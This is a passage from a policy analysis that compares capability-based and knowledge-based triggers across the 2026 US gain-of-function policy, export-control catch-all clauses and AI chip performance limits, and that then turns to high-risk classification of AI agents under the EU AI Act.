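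The policy prohibits only the gain-of-function studies that meet its definition, so the infection-prevention director Shahbaz Salehi overstates its reach when he objects to "completely ending funding for gain-of-function studies" in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). In the same article, the consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another oversight committee would fill. One is the 2017 panel's dependence on referrals. Neither side has estimated how many useful studies the policy will stop or how much it will reduce the chance of an accident.

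### The deadlines of October and November 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days from its issuance to establish the review body and 120 days to publish guidance for research institutions. The lists of entities of concern were also due within 120 days. Counted from July 20, the deadlines fell on October 18 and November 17. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the release on July 28, which moves them to October 26 and November 25.

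NIH appears to have missed the November 17 date. On November 24, *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, Harvard Medical School's tracker for research staff, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep watching for agency guidance. The tracker also listed guidance that NIH had published on November 13 for another biosecurity policy, on the screening of synthetic DNA.

There is less evidence about the other deadlines. By early December, the government does not seem to have publicly announced the review body's members or the lists of entities. But it may have set up the body without publicity, and the policy requires it to publish the lists only "as appropriate". None of the October and November deadlines has clearly been met.

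The delay keeps projects that NIH flagged in 2025 paused, including any that the new definition would allow, because the suspension under Executive Order 14292 lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and the review process exists. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up review committees and train researchers to recognize dangerous gain-of-function research.

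## Catch-all clauses in export control

The White House dropped its list of pathogens in 2026 because a list misses whatever is not on it. Export control officials had faced the same problem with goods decades earlier, but they kept their lists and added a second rule to cover unlisted goods.

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad, and to whom. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies them to dual-use goods, software and technology through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS starts from a published control list of items with technical specifications, which works as a capability trigger. For example, the regulations define a missile as any rocket or drone that can deliver at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometers, so a rocket built to launch satellites can count as a missile.

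A catch-all clause extends control to unlisted items when the exporter knows or suspects that they are going to a dangerous end use or end user, or when the government has said so. In a talk, *“Catch All” Controls*, Commerce Department analyst Brian Nilsson (2000) explained that the principle is to consider who will receive a product and what they will do with it, regardless of what the product itself can do. Such a clause could apply to a wide range of goods because, by his figures, unlisted items made up more than 95% of US exports.

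### Iraq and the 1990 initiative

US officials realized in the 1970s that other countries could build weapons of mass destruction partly from common goods that needed no export license. In the early 1980s they introduced a catch-all clause, but only for nuclear uses. After the Cold War ended, the government took many items off the control list. According to Nilsson, the Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licenses in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Around the time of the Gulf War, officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

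President Bush's press secretary, Fitzwater (1990), announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on December 13, 1990. It lengthened the list of controlled items by putting worldwide controls on 50 chemicals that can go into chemical weapons. It also required licenses for exports that might be related to missiles or to chemical or biological weapons, and it threatened penalties for US citizens who knowingly helped spread missile technology or chemical weapons. Bush (1991), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, reported to Congress that the rules came out on March 13, 1991. The White House (1991) had explained the week before that they would cover exporters and citizens who "know or are informed" that they are assisting a foreign weapons program. The US rules are still organized around those two conditions.

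Unlisted goods were only part of the failure of export controls on Iraq. The Wisconsin Project, a research group on nuclear arms control, examined 771 licenses, worth $1.5 billion, that the Commerce Department approved for exports to Iraq from 1985 through 1990. The goods included advanced computers and precision machine tools, and the buyers included organizations that US intelligence officials knew were working on nuclear weapons and missiles. The group contended that the department approved some sales without consulting the Defense, State or Energy Departments, even though federal rules required it. A catch-all clause would not have helped in these cases, because it can only bring a sale to an official's attention, and officials had already reviewed and allowed these sales.

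Part of the initiative did address the buyers, by requiring licenses for any goods going to a company, ministry or project on a public list of those "engaged in activities of proliferation concern", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports*. The article pointed out that this could affect important firms, such as the German defense company MBB, which had helped Iraq make missiles.

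### End uses and end users in the US rules

An American exporter first checks the control list and a country chart to see whether an item needs a license for its destination. If it doesn't, the exporter still has to consider who will use the item and for what. BIS's *General Prohibitions* bars anyone from knowingly exporting any item covered by the regulations, without a license, to an end use or end user that Part 744 prohibits.

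The end uses include nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. Under BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, an exporter needs a license for any item, even an ordinary one, if it learns that someone will use the item to design, produce, stockpile or maintain chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Some other clauses cover fewer items. For example, the rule on military users in China applies only to items on a special list, although the rule on military users in Russia and Belarus applies to every item under the regulations. The government can also add end uses as its concerns change. In November 2026 it added one for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

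For end users, the main tool is the Entity List, which names organizations and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to its national security or foreign policy interests. A buyer's presence on the list can be enough to require a license, whatever the goods are for. This is closer to a trigger based on observed behavior than to one based on intended use, although the behavior is the buyer's and the item itself may never have been used.

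### What counts as knowing

A seller can rarely be certain what a buyer will do, so the seller's responsibility depends largely on the knowledge standard, the degree of awareness that makes a person responsible. BIS's definition of knowledge covers certainty, near certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. The definition sets no percentage for "high probability", so people can disagree about what qualifies, as they can with "substantial risk" in the biosecurity policy.

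The wording responds to willful blindness, in which people deliberately avoid learning what they would rather not know. In practice, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, it raises the question "What did you really think was happening?" The blog notes that the same standard has been in a US law against foreign bribery since 1988 and helps prosecutors deal with companies that pay bribes through third-party agents. The standard has been in the export regulations since 1996.

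To help exporters answer that question, BIS publishes examples of red flags, which are abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. In one, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. In others, the buyer knows little about the product but still wants it, or the shipping route makes no sense.

An exporter who sees no red flags may generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate. An exporter who sees red flags must inquire and decide whether the answers explain them. If concerns remain, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a license application. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling salespeople to stop customers from discussing the end use. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability and is usually an aggravating factor.

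The government can also remove an exporter's doubt about whether it needs a license. When the catch-all rules first came in, Nilsson recalled, exporters objected that they didn't know which end users and end uses concerned the government. Officials responded with what exporters call "is informed" notices. BIS may tell a company, or announce publicly, that certain exports require a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to weapons work. The company then needs a license whatever it believes about the buyer, and if the goods are already on their way, it must stop and obtain one. But a company that knew about the weapons use from other evidence can't use the lack of a notice as a defense.

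These rules apply only to items under US jurisdiction, which leaves out a foreign product sold from one foreign country to another. A separate rule covers Americans who help with such sales. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the government's online code of regulations, bars them from giving "support" to certain weapons programs or military-intelligence users without a license. Support includes any contract, service or job that the person knows may assist such a program, including financing a purchase or arranging freight, so an American bank employee could break the rule without handling the goods.

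### An order for six pumps

Suppose a company in Ohio makes a stainless-steel pump for food factories. Its engineers find no entry on the control list that fits the pump. A trading company abroad orders six, saying they are for a fruit-juice plant. The United States doesn't restrict exports of ordinary goods to that country, and neither the trading company nor the plant is on the Entity List. On these facts, the Ohio company can ship the pumps without a license, and it doesn't have to check that the plant exists.

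Before shipping, the company also learns that the buyer wants 120-volt motors, although the country's supply is 220 volts. The buyer declines the installation and training that customers normally take, and gives a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. BIS's guidance lists all of these circumstances. They may have innocent explanations, but the company now has a duty to ask for them.

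The company asks who will use the pumps, where and for what. If the juice plant confirms the order, explains that its production line runs on imported 120-volt equipment and shows that its own mechanics will install the pumps, the company can reasonably treat the red flags as resolved. It may then ship without a license.

But suppose the buyer's answers are vague, and a salesperson remembers hearing the buyer mention a military chemical institute at a trade fair. BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole company, so the managers aren't protected if the salesperson never told them. If the company ships anyway, BIS may conclude that it was aware of a high probability of weapons use. The company's safe choices are to cancel the order or apply for a license.

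BIS would normally consult other departments, most often Defense, Energy and State. The reviewers have to decide whether the pumps would make a "material contribution" to chemical weapons, and if so BIS must deny the license. They consider the exact end use, how much the pumps would add to it, the importing country's record on weapons proliferation, any guarantees from the buyer and whether a contract already existed. Before denying the license, BIS sends the company a letter with its reasons, and the denial follows 45 days later unless BIS accepts the company's answer.

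The company's duties change because it learns more about the buyer, while the pump's specifications and capability stay the same. That makes the trigger more flexible than a list, but two companies selling identical pumps to the same buyer can have different duties, depending on what their staff happened to hear.

### Articles 4 and 5 of the EU regulation

EU law also combines a list with a catch-all clause, but its requirements vary with how much the exporter knows. Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021) requires a license, which it calls an authorisation, for items on its control list. Article 4 covers unlisted items intended for weapons of mass destruction or missiles that can deliver them, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods previously exported illegally.

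An exporter needs a license if the authorities have informed it that the items "are or may be intended" for one of these uses. An exporter who is aware of such a use without official notice must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license. This duty applies only if the exporter is aware that the items *are* intended for the use, so the authorities can require a license for a possible use that the exporter would not have to report. Member states may also pass laws requiring a license if the exporter merely has "grounds for suspecting" such a use.

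| What the exporter has | United States | EU, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Official notice | Needs a license | Needs a license |
| Knowledge of a prohibited use | Needs a license | Must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require one |
| Unexplained warning signs | Should drop the sale or put the facts before BIS | Needs a license only if national law requires one on suspicion |

American export rules count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge. An American company with strong evidence but no proof may therefore have to apply for a license, while a European competitor with the same evidence might argue that it only has a suspicion.

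Because member states can choose whether to legislate on suspicion, the rules also differ within the EU. A seller in one member state may need a license for the six pumps while a seller in another, with the same doubts about the same buyer, does not. The European Commission (2026) publishes a notice of national measures so that exporters can see which controls apply where. A state that requires a license under Article 4 must normally inform the other states about the items and end users concerned. Without that exchange, a buyer stopped in one country could order from another.

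Article 5 applies the same three degrees of awareness to unlisted items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Here the prohibited uses are internal repression and serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. Export includes sending software abroad electronically or making it available to people outside the EU.

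The article extends beyond Article 4 to uses unrelated to weapons of mass destruction or embargoed armies, but it applies only to tools specially designed for covert surveillance. A police force could use ordinary data-analysis software to track dissidents, and the seller could argue that the software was not specially designed for that purpose. A clause based only on use would not have this gap.

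Under Article 5, a catch-all decision can also lead to something like a list. If all member states agree that essentially identical transactions should require a license, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations. Exporters elsewhere in the EU then no longer have to identify the risk themselves. Because the agreement must be unanimous, one government can prevent publication.

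### Licenses, denials and enforcement cases

Governments publish a good deal about licensing but very little about catch-all clauses. The European Commission (2026) reported that EU member states authorized dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024, about 3% of all EU goods exports to the rest of the world, and denied 487 transactions. For 2022, Cooley's *EU Report Provides Key Industry Insights Into Export Controls on Dual-Use Items* (2025) gives €57.3 billion in authorizations and €0.98 billion in denials, which means authorities refused less than 2% by value of the exports they decided on that year. These totals combine listed and unlisted items, so they don't show how many sales the catch-all clauses stopped.

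Even a separate count of denials would miss much of the clauses' effect. If the Ohio company cancels the pump order because the buyer's answers worry it, the clause has worked, but officials have no denial to record, so the clauses look weaker than they are. The count would also leave out a buyer who lied convincingly and received the pumps, which would make the clauses look too strong. Nobody has good figures for either kind of case.

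Even the figures for licensed trade lack detail. Global authorizations, which are EU licenses that let one exporter send several items to several buyers or countries, made up 47% of the authorized value in 2024. Because member states' practices differ, the European Commission gives no precise breakdown of that trade by type of item or destination.

The knowledge standard can be difficult to apply to companies. BIS accused Amplifier Research of making illegal exports and, in a further charge, of "acting with knowledge" that they were illegal. Export Law Blog objected that the regulations don't explain when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. BIS's guidance says that an employee's knowledge can count against the firm, but also that the guidance neither changes nor interprets the regulations. The blog's criticism of the regulations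 is therefore reasonable, even if a prudent company would follow the guidance.

The law firm GW Thompson Law raised a related doubt about another case, in which an outside source had sent the exporter a tip. BIS's charging letter didn't address whether anyone had read the tip. An unread warning is weak evidence of what people believed, though a company that habitually leaves such messages unopened looks more like it is avoiding the facts.

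### Can sellers judge their buyers?

Exporters' main complaint is uncertainty. With a control list, an engineer can compare a product with a number, but under a catch-all clause, a sales department has to judge a stranger's intentions, and the company may be penalized if it judges badly. BIS proposed a new definition of knowledge in 2004, but the current regulations still contain the wording that its notice quoted as then in force, including the phrase "high probability".

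Diligence also costs money, and it can extend well beyond the seller. BIS recommends that banks check their customers, and where appropriate their customers' customers, against lists of firms that have shipped certain high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. Nilsson, who defended catch-all clauses, acknowledged that they had at times burdened both government and industry. A large manufacturer can pay specialists to check buyers, but a small one may find it cheaper to refuse every unfamiliar buyer from certain countries, including honest ones.

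The knowledge standard also gives companies some reason to learn less. BIS forbids a company to cut off information that reaches it "in the normal course of business", but without red flags the company has no general duty to seek more. A manufacturer that installs every pump itself will see the factory and meet the staff, while a web shop that takes a card number and an address will learn almost nothing about the buyer. Under BIS's guidance the web shop can have fewer duties than the manufacturer, even though a weapons program could buy from the web shop more easily.

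Defenders of catch-all clauses can reply that a list alone is much easier to avoid. Anyone can read the specifications and order something just below them, and Iraq's use of low-level goods showed that a weapons program can manage with such items. Adding every useful pump, valve and computer to the list would close this gap, but it would also require licenses for a vast amount of harmless trade, most of which needs no license under a catch-all clause. This is a convincing case for using both a list and a catch-all clause, but it is still difficult to learn what a buyer intends.

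Companies can get around lists of buyers by ordering through a subsidiary or starting again under a new name. Some of BIS's red flags address this, such as a new customer that shares senior managers with a listed company. In September 2025 the bureau also extended its controls to affiliates of certain listed entities. It suspended that rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027.

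False statements about the end use are harder to deal with. A buyer with a plausible company, a real juice plant and no odd requests raises no red flags, so the seller may believe whatever it says. For a few specialized products, BIS treats a mismatch between the buyer's statement and the order as a red flag, as when a customer denies making advanced chips but orders equipment used almost entirely for making them. The seller can then test the statement against the equipment's capability. That test doesn't work for a pump or a general-purpose AI agent, because both have too many ordinary uses.

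## Performance limits on exported AI chips

US officials tried to rely less on judging the buyer when controlling exports of advanced AI chips. China encourages its civilian companies and its armed forces to share technology, so a seller often can't tell which of them will use a chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave this as a reason why controls based on sellers' knowledge were becoming less effective. From October 2022, a company needed a license to send any chip above certain performance limits to China, whoever had ordered it, and BIS would deny most applications by default.

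The limits, the revisions and most of the chips' specifications are public, so we can follow what happened to this capability trigger in unusual detail.

### The first limits and the chips designed around them

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The exchange speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. The processing score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length, which is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number.

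A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so anyone with that document could check the score.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had a chip, the A100, that exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November 2022 it was selling a version for China, the A800, that exchanged data at only 400. An analyst quoted by The Express Tribune described the A800 as "a repackaged A100". Nvidia replied, correctly, that it met the government's "clear test", as AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports.

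Nvidia then did the same with its next chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, exchanged data at about half the speed, around 300 gigabytes per second according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*, though Nvidia would not disclose the exact differences. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023) explains that companies making such versions left peak processing performance unchanged. The H100's peak is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, based on figures in CodeSOTA's *H200. Specs, benchmarks, $/hr* (2026). The H800 would therefore have scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it needed no license because it did not meet the other condition, on data exchange speed.

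Chinese firms could buy the H800 for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in *The H20 Problem* that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips, mostly H800s and the later H20.

### A new formula in October 2023

BIS (2023) concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. It dropped the condition on data exchange, around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese versions, and rewrote the processing score. Companies had complained that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry and that the old rule allowed several ways of counting them. The new score, total processing performance (TPP), is:

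TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

In a multiply-accumulate operation, a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. This counts as two operations on datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2.

BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could have ordered a larger number of small chips and combined them to match a restricted one. The two measures produced two levels of control for data-center chips:

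| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, normally denied |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, normally denied |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notify BIS first |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notify BIS first |

The lower level let BIS review a chip before shipment and refuse the export within 25 days. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* calls this level a "gray zone", aimed largely at chips like the A800 and H800.

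The rule also depended on intended use. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 was exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centers, so two chips with the same score could have different statuses if one company designed and marketed its chip only for gaming. The exemption did not apply above 4,800. An Nvidia filing reproduced in Wccftech's *US Government Restricts Exports of NVIDIA’s China-Exclusive H800 & A800 AI GPUs* lists the RTX 4090, a gaming card, among the newly restricted products.

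### How the H20 stayed below the limits

The research firm Rhodium Group thought the revision would discourage further attempts, but Nvidia designed another chip for China. In *All In* (2023), Rhodium summarized the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" developing a high-performance chip for China, because the rules would be updated to cover it.

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. That is 74 trillion multiply-accumulate operations, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 limit. Its 8-bit speed gives the same TPP.

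The H20 also had to stay below a density of 3.2, because its TPP was over 1,600. Nvidia appears to have used the same large processor as in the H100, with only 78 of its 144 blocks of cores active. FPSBench's *GPU Comparison* lists that processor at 814 square millimeters. The inactive blocks count toward the area, so the density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. If Nvidia had achieved the same performance with a processor smaller than 740 square millimeters, it would have had to notify BIS.

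Neither measure included memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Memory bandwidth is usually the bottleneck in inference, the running of a model after training. The H20 had high memory bandwidth, and the Institute for Progress estimates that it was 20% faster at inference than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China. Inference had seemed secondary when BIS chose its measures, but by 2025 developers were using it to generate training data and to let models reason for longer before answering. As a result, a chip's arithmetic performance, which the limits still measured correctly, had become a poorer guide to its usefulness.

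### Stopping the H20 through its end use

In April 2025 the US government stopped H20 exports without changing the performance limits. It sent Nvidia an "is informed" notice, which requires a license whatever the seller believes about the buyer. According to an editor's note in *The H20 Problem*, the notice relied on a 2022 rule against supplying chips for supercomputers in China. That rule also covers chips far below the performance limits, and it applied to the H20 because of what buyers might build with the chip.

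The Institute for Progress had argued just before this that Nvidia had good reason to be suspicious. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. To avoid building a supercomputer, they would have had to spread the chips across around 500 data centers, with fewer than about 2,700 in each, even though AI companies gain a lot from putting their chips in one place. Tencent's own publications also suggested that it had trained a large model on H20s. This was strong circumstantial evidence, but it depended on the size of the order. A buyer who wanted 3,000 chips could have built a supercomputer without raising the same suspicion.

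The stop lasted only a few months. The Trump administration allowed sales again in August 2025, and in September the Chinese government told its companies not to buy Nvidia's products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025).

### The short-lived control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended performance limits from chips to AI models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a license to export the weights of certain models anywhere in the world. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on suitable hardware.

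The control, as described in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Some laws use similar compute thresholds for AI models in general. Companies could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it. BIS would normally refuse a license for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners, including Japan and Germany.

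The control left out any model whose developer had published its weights. It also left out unpublished models less powerful than the best published one, so the effective limit would have risen as open models improved. This avoided restricting models when foreigners could already download an equivalent, but it also exempted a highly capable model once its weights were published, even though publication is the easiest way for a foreign military to get it.

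BIS added a duty for cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. If a US subsidiary of a company headquartered outside those countries used a provider's chips to train a model above the threshold, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. The duty thus combined a numerical threshold with a question about the customer's plans.

Companies were to begin complying on May 15, 2025, but BIS abandoned the framework that month, so the control on model weights was never tested in practice. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that BIS was concerned about harm to US innovation and to relations with partner countries. BIS promised a replacement, but the chip policy of January 2026 covered much less.

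### Guidance for sellers and cloud providers

When BIS dropped the framework, it issued guidance that relied much more on what companies know. Masuda Funai's *Beyond the Chip* (2025) explains that Americans who provide cloud computing could need a license if they knew customers would use it to train AI models for parties in restricted countries. BIS also published warning signs that chips were being diverted to China. One was a data center without enough power, cooling or space for the chips it had ordered, which a seller can check without guessing at anyone's intentions.

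A separate rule depends on where a company has its headquarters. Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS added this rule because it had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China.

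The abandoned framework caused confusion here too, because it had moved part of this requirement to a different section of the regulations. Once BIS said it wouldn't enforce the framework, exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement had not lapsed, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owner, which can take some work, but ownership records are easier to check than a customer's plans.

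### The January 2026 policy

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. On January 13, 2026, BIS changed its licensing policy to match. The 2023 limits still determine which chips need a license, but BIS now considers applications for some of those chips case by case.

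A chip qualifies if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Compute Law Blog. The H200 is well under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Its TPP is more than six times that of the H20, which the government had stopped only nine months earlier. Memory bandwidth is what made the H20 so useful, but the new limit on it is high enough to allow both chips.

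BIS added conditions on quantity and use. Exporters may ship to China at most half as many of each chip as US customers have bought. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that this would allow up to 850,000 H200s, half of the 1.7 million it assumes Nvidia has sold in the United States. Sellers must also screen customers and have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. BIS also restricts giving remote access to users in China and seven other places. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these terms as difficult to audit and enforce.

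By then, renting chips had become an obvious alternative to buying them. The institute describes cloud access to advanced chips as "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies, since a Chinese developer can use a chip in another country without anyone exporting it to China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. BIS can already regulate much of this access through licenses and their conditions, according to Morrison Foerster, but the bill could simplify licensing and enforcement.

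### Numerical limits and their critics

The main advantage of a numerical limit is that companies can apply it before they sell anything. The first version, from 2022, was hard to use, and one commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. The 2023 formula is much easier to use, and checking the H20 against it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

When Nvidia made the weaker A800, H800 and H20 to comply with the limits, it did what the limits required, so these chips don't prove that performance limits fail. The Institute for Progress, a strong critic of how BIS ran the controls, says that Chinese companies would probably have developed powerful models much faster with full access to the best American chips. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The more serious problem was what BIS chose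 to measure. Nvidia could cut data exchange in the A800 and H800, and arithmetic performance in the H20, while keeping much of what its customers wanted.

Buyers can also get around limits on single chips by connecting many of them. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) argues that performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip when buyers can build similar networks. It estimates that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones at about 50% higher cost. That supports limiting the number of chips as well as their performance, as BIS did in 2026.

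Analysts also disagree about whether the limits should change over time. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* contrasts the Biden administration's fixed threshold with a reported Trump administration plan to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". A fixed threshold becomes stricter in practice as better chips come out, while a relative one preserves the gap but lets the buyer's absolute capability grow. ITIF supports selling the H200 because it is no longer Nvidia's best chip, and because a ban gives Chinese chipmakers the protected market their government wants. The Institute for Progress answers that those chipmakers can't meet demand, so American chips would add to China's computing power without replacing domestic ones. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the controls, so choosing a threshold can't settle it.

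### What sellers can find out

Rules based on knowledge and end use covered the H20 chip when the performance limits did not, and they can also apply to cloud services that involve no shipment. But they work only if someone can see what the buyer is doing.

Recent criminal cases show how buyers try to prevent that. In the case prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, a network allegedly used false buyers to make at least $160 million worth of chips appear to be for customers in the United States or places such as Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced the maker's labels with those of an invented brand, according to Morrison Foerster. A seller who thought the chips were staying in the United States would have had little reason to ask about China.

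Other alleged schemes were less careful. One company, ALX Solutions, was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips it exported, and it was paid by firms not named on the shipping documents. Its bank and its suppliers could each have noticed part of this. These cases involve people who got caught, so they probably make smuggling look easier to detect than it is.

The same cases count against relying on performance limits alone. The chips exceeded the limits, and everyone involved could have looked up their scores, but someone could still relabel a chip as an "adapter". Both kinds of rule need reliable information about where the chips go.

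Cloud providers are better placed than chip sellers to obtain evidence of how chips are used. A seller may never see a chip again, while a provider keeps the hardware and can record who logs in, when and from where. Morrison Foerster recommends keeping such logs, partly because investigators may ask for them. The logs won't show what a customer plans to do with a finished model, but they give the provider continuing evidence of use. A company that hosts AI agents for customers could collect such evidence in much the same way.

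## The EU AI Act and the intended purpose of an agent

Under the EU AI Act, classification starts from a system's "intended purpose". Article 3(12) defines this as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The definition does not depend on what the provider knows about actual use, whereas a US exporter has to consider what a buyer will do with a product. If a provider learns from usage logs that customers are screening job applicants with its meeting assistant, the assistant's intended purpose is still the same on the wording of the definition.

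A system's intended purpose largely decides whether it is high-risk, the class with the Act's heaviest duties. The provider's duties include managing the system's risks, keeping technical documentation and making human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

The most detailed guide to the classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ended on July 23, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software. As of early December, the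 Commission does not appear to have published it, so the details below could still change.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first concerns products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as elevators and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only shortens the wait for an elevator no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. Whether a system is high-risk in this first way therefore depends on what would happen if it failed, as well as on its purpose.

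Most office agents are more likely to count as high-risk under the second route, Annex III. The annex lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of these uses. The provider has to decide whether it does before the system goes on the market.

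Annex III resembles an export control list, but it lists uses instead of goods. It has no catch-all clause. The Commission can add uses under conditions set out in the Act, but until it does, an agent for an unlisted purpose is not high-risk under Annex III, however much damage it could do. Running a shop isn't a listed use, so Anthropic's vending-machine agent would not have been high-risk on this basis.

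Article 6(3) also lets some systems out. A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system is intended for any one of these tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improving finished human work, such as polishing a text that a person has drafted;
- detecting departures from past decision patterns, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing the human assessment;
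- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant law.

The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly, because they are meant for systems that don't materially influence a decision. None applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work.

Providers themselves decide whether an exception applies. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, a duty that the Digital Omnibus simplified but kept. Authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. These checks matter given the California Report's warning about the New York law, under which companies alone judged whether the rule covered them. Registration at least gives inspectors a list of exempted systems to start from,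 but it doesn't help them find a system whose provider never thought it had a listed use, because that provider would not have registered it.

### From summarizing meetings to ranking applicants

Suppose a company sells an office agent that can join video calls, read files, write documents and send email. The provider could offer the same agent, with the same model and tools, for several purposes:

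| Intended purpose | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize budget meetings | Not high-risk | Not a listed use |
| Arrange job interviews | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Rank job applicants | High-risk | Evaluates candidates |
| Score employees' contributions to meetings for their appraisals | High-risk | Evaluates performance at work |

Ranking applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe a tool that gives recruiters a list such as "top 5 candidates", which they can override. The tool is still high-risk because recruiters rely on its scores as a primary input. A provider therefore can't avoid the classification by adding a person who approves the result. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so it would make little sense for it to exempt a tool from that status.

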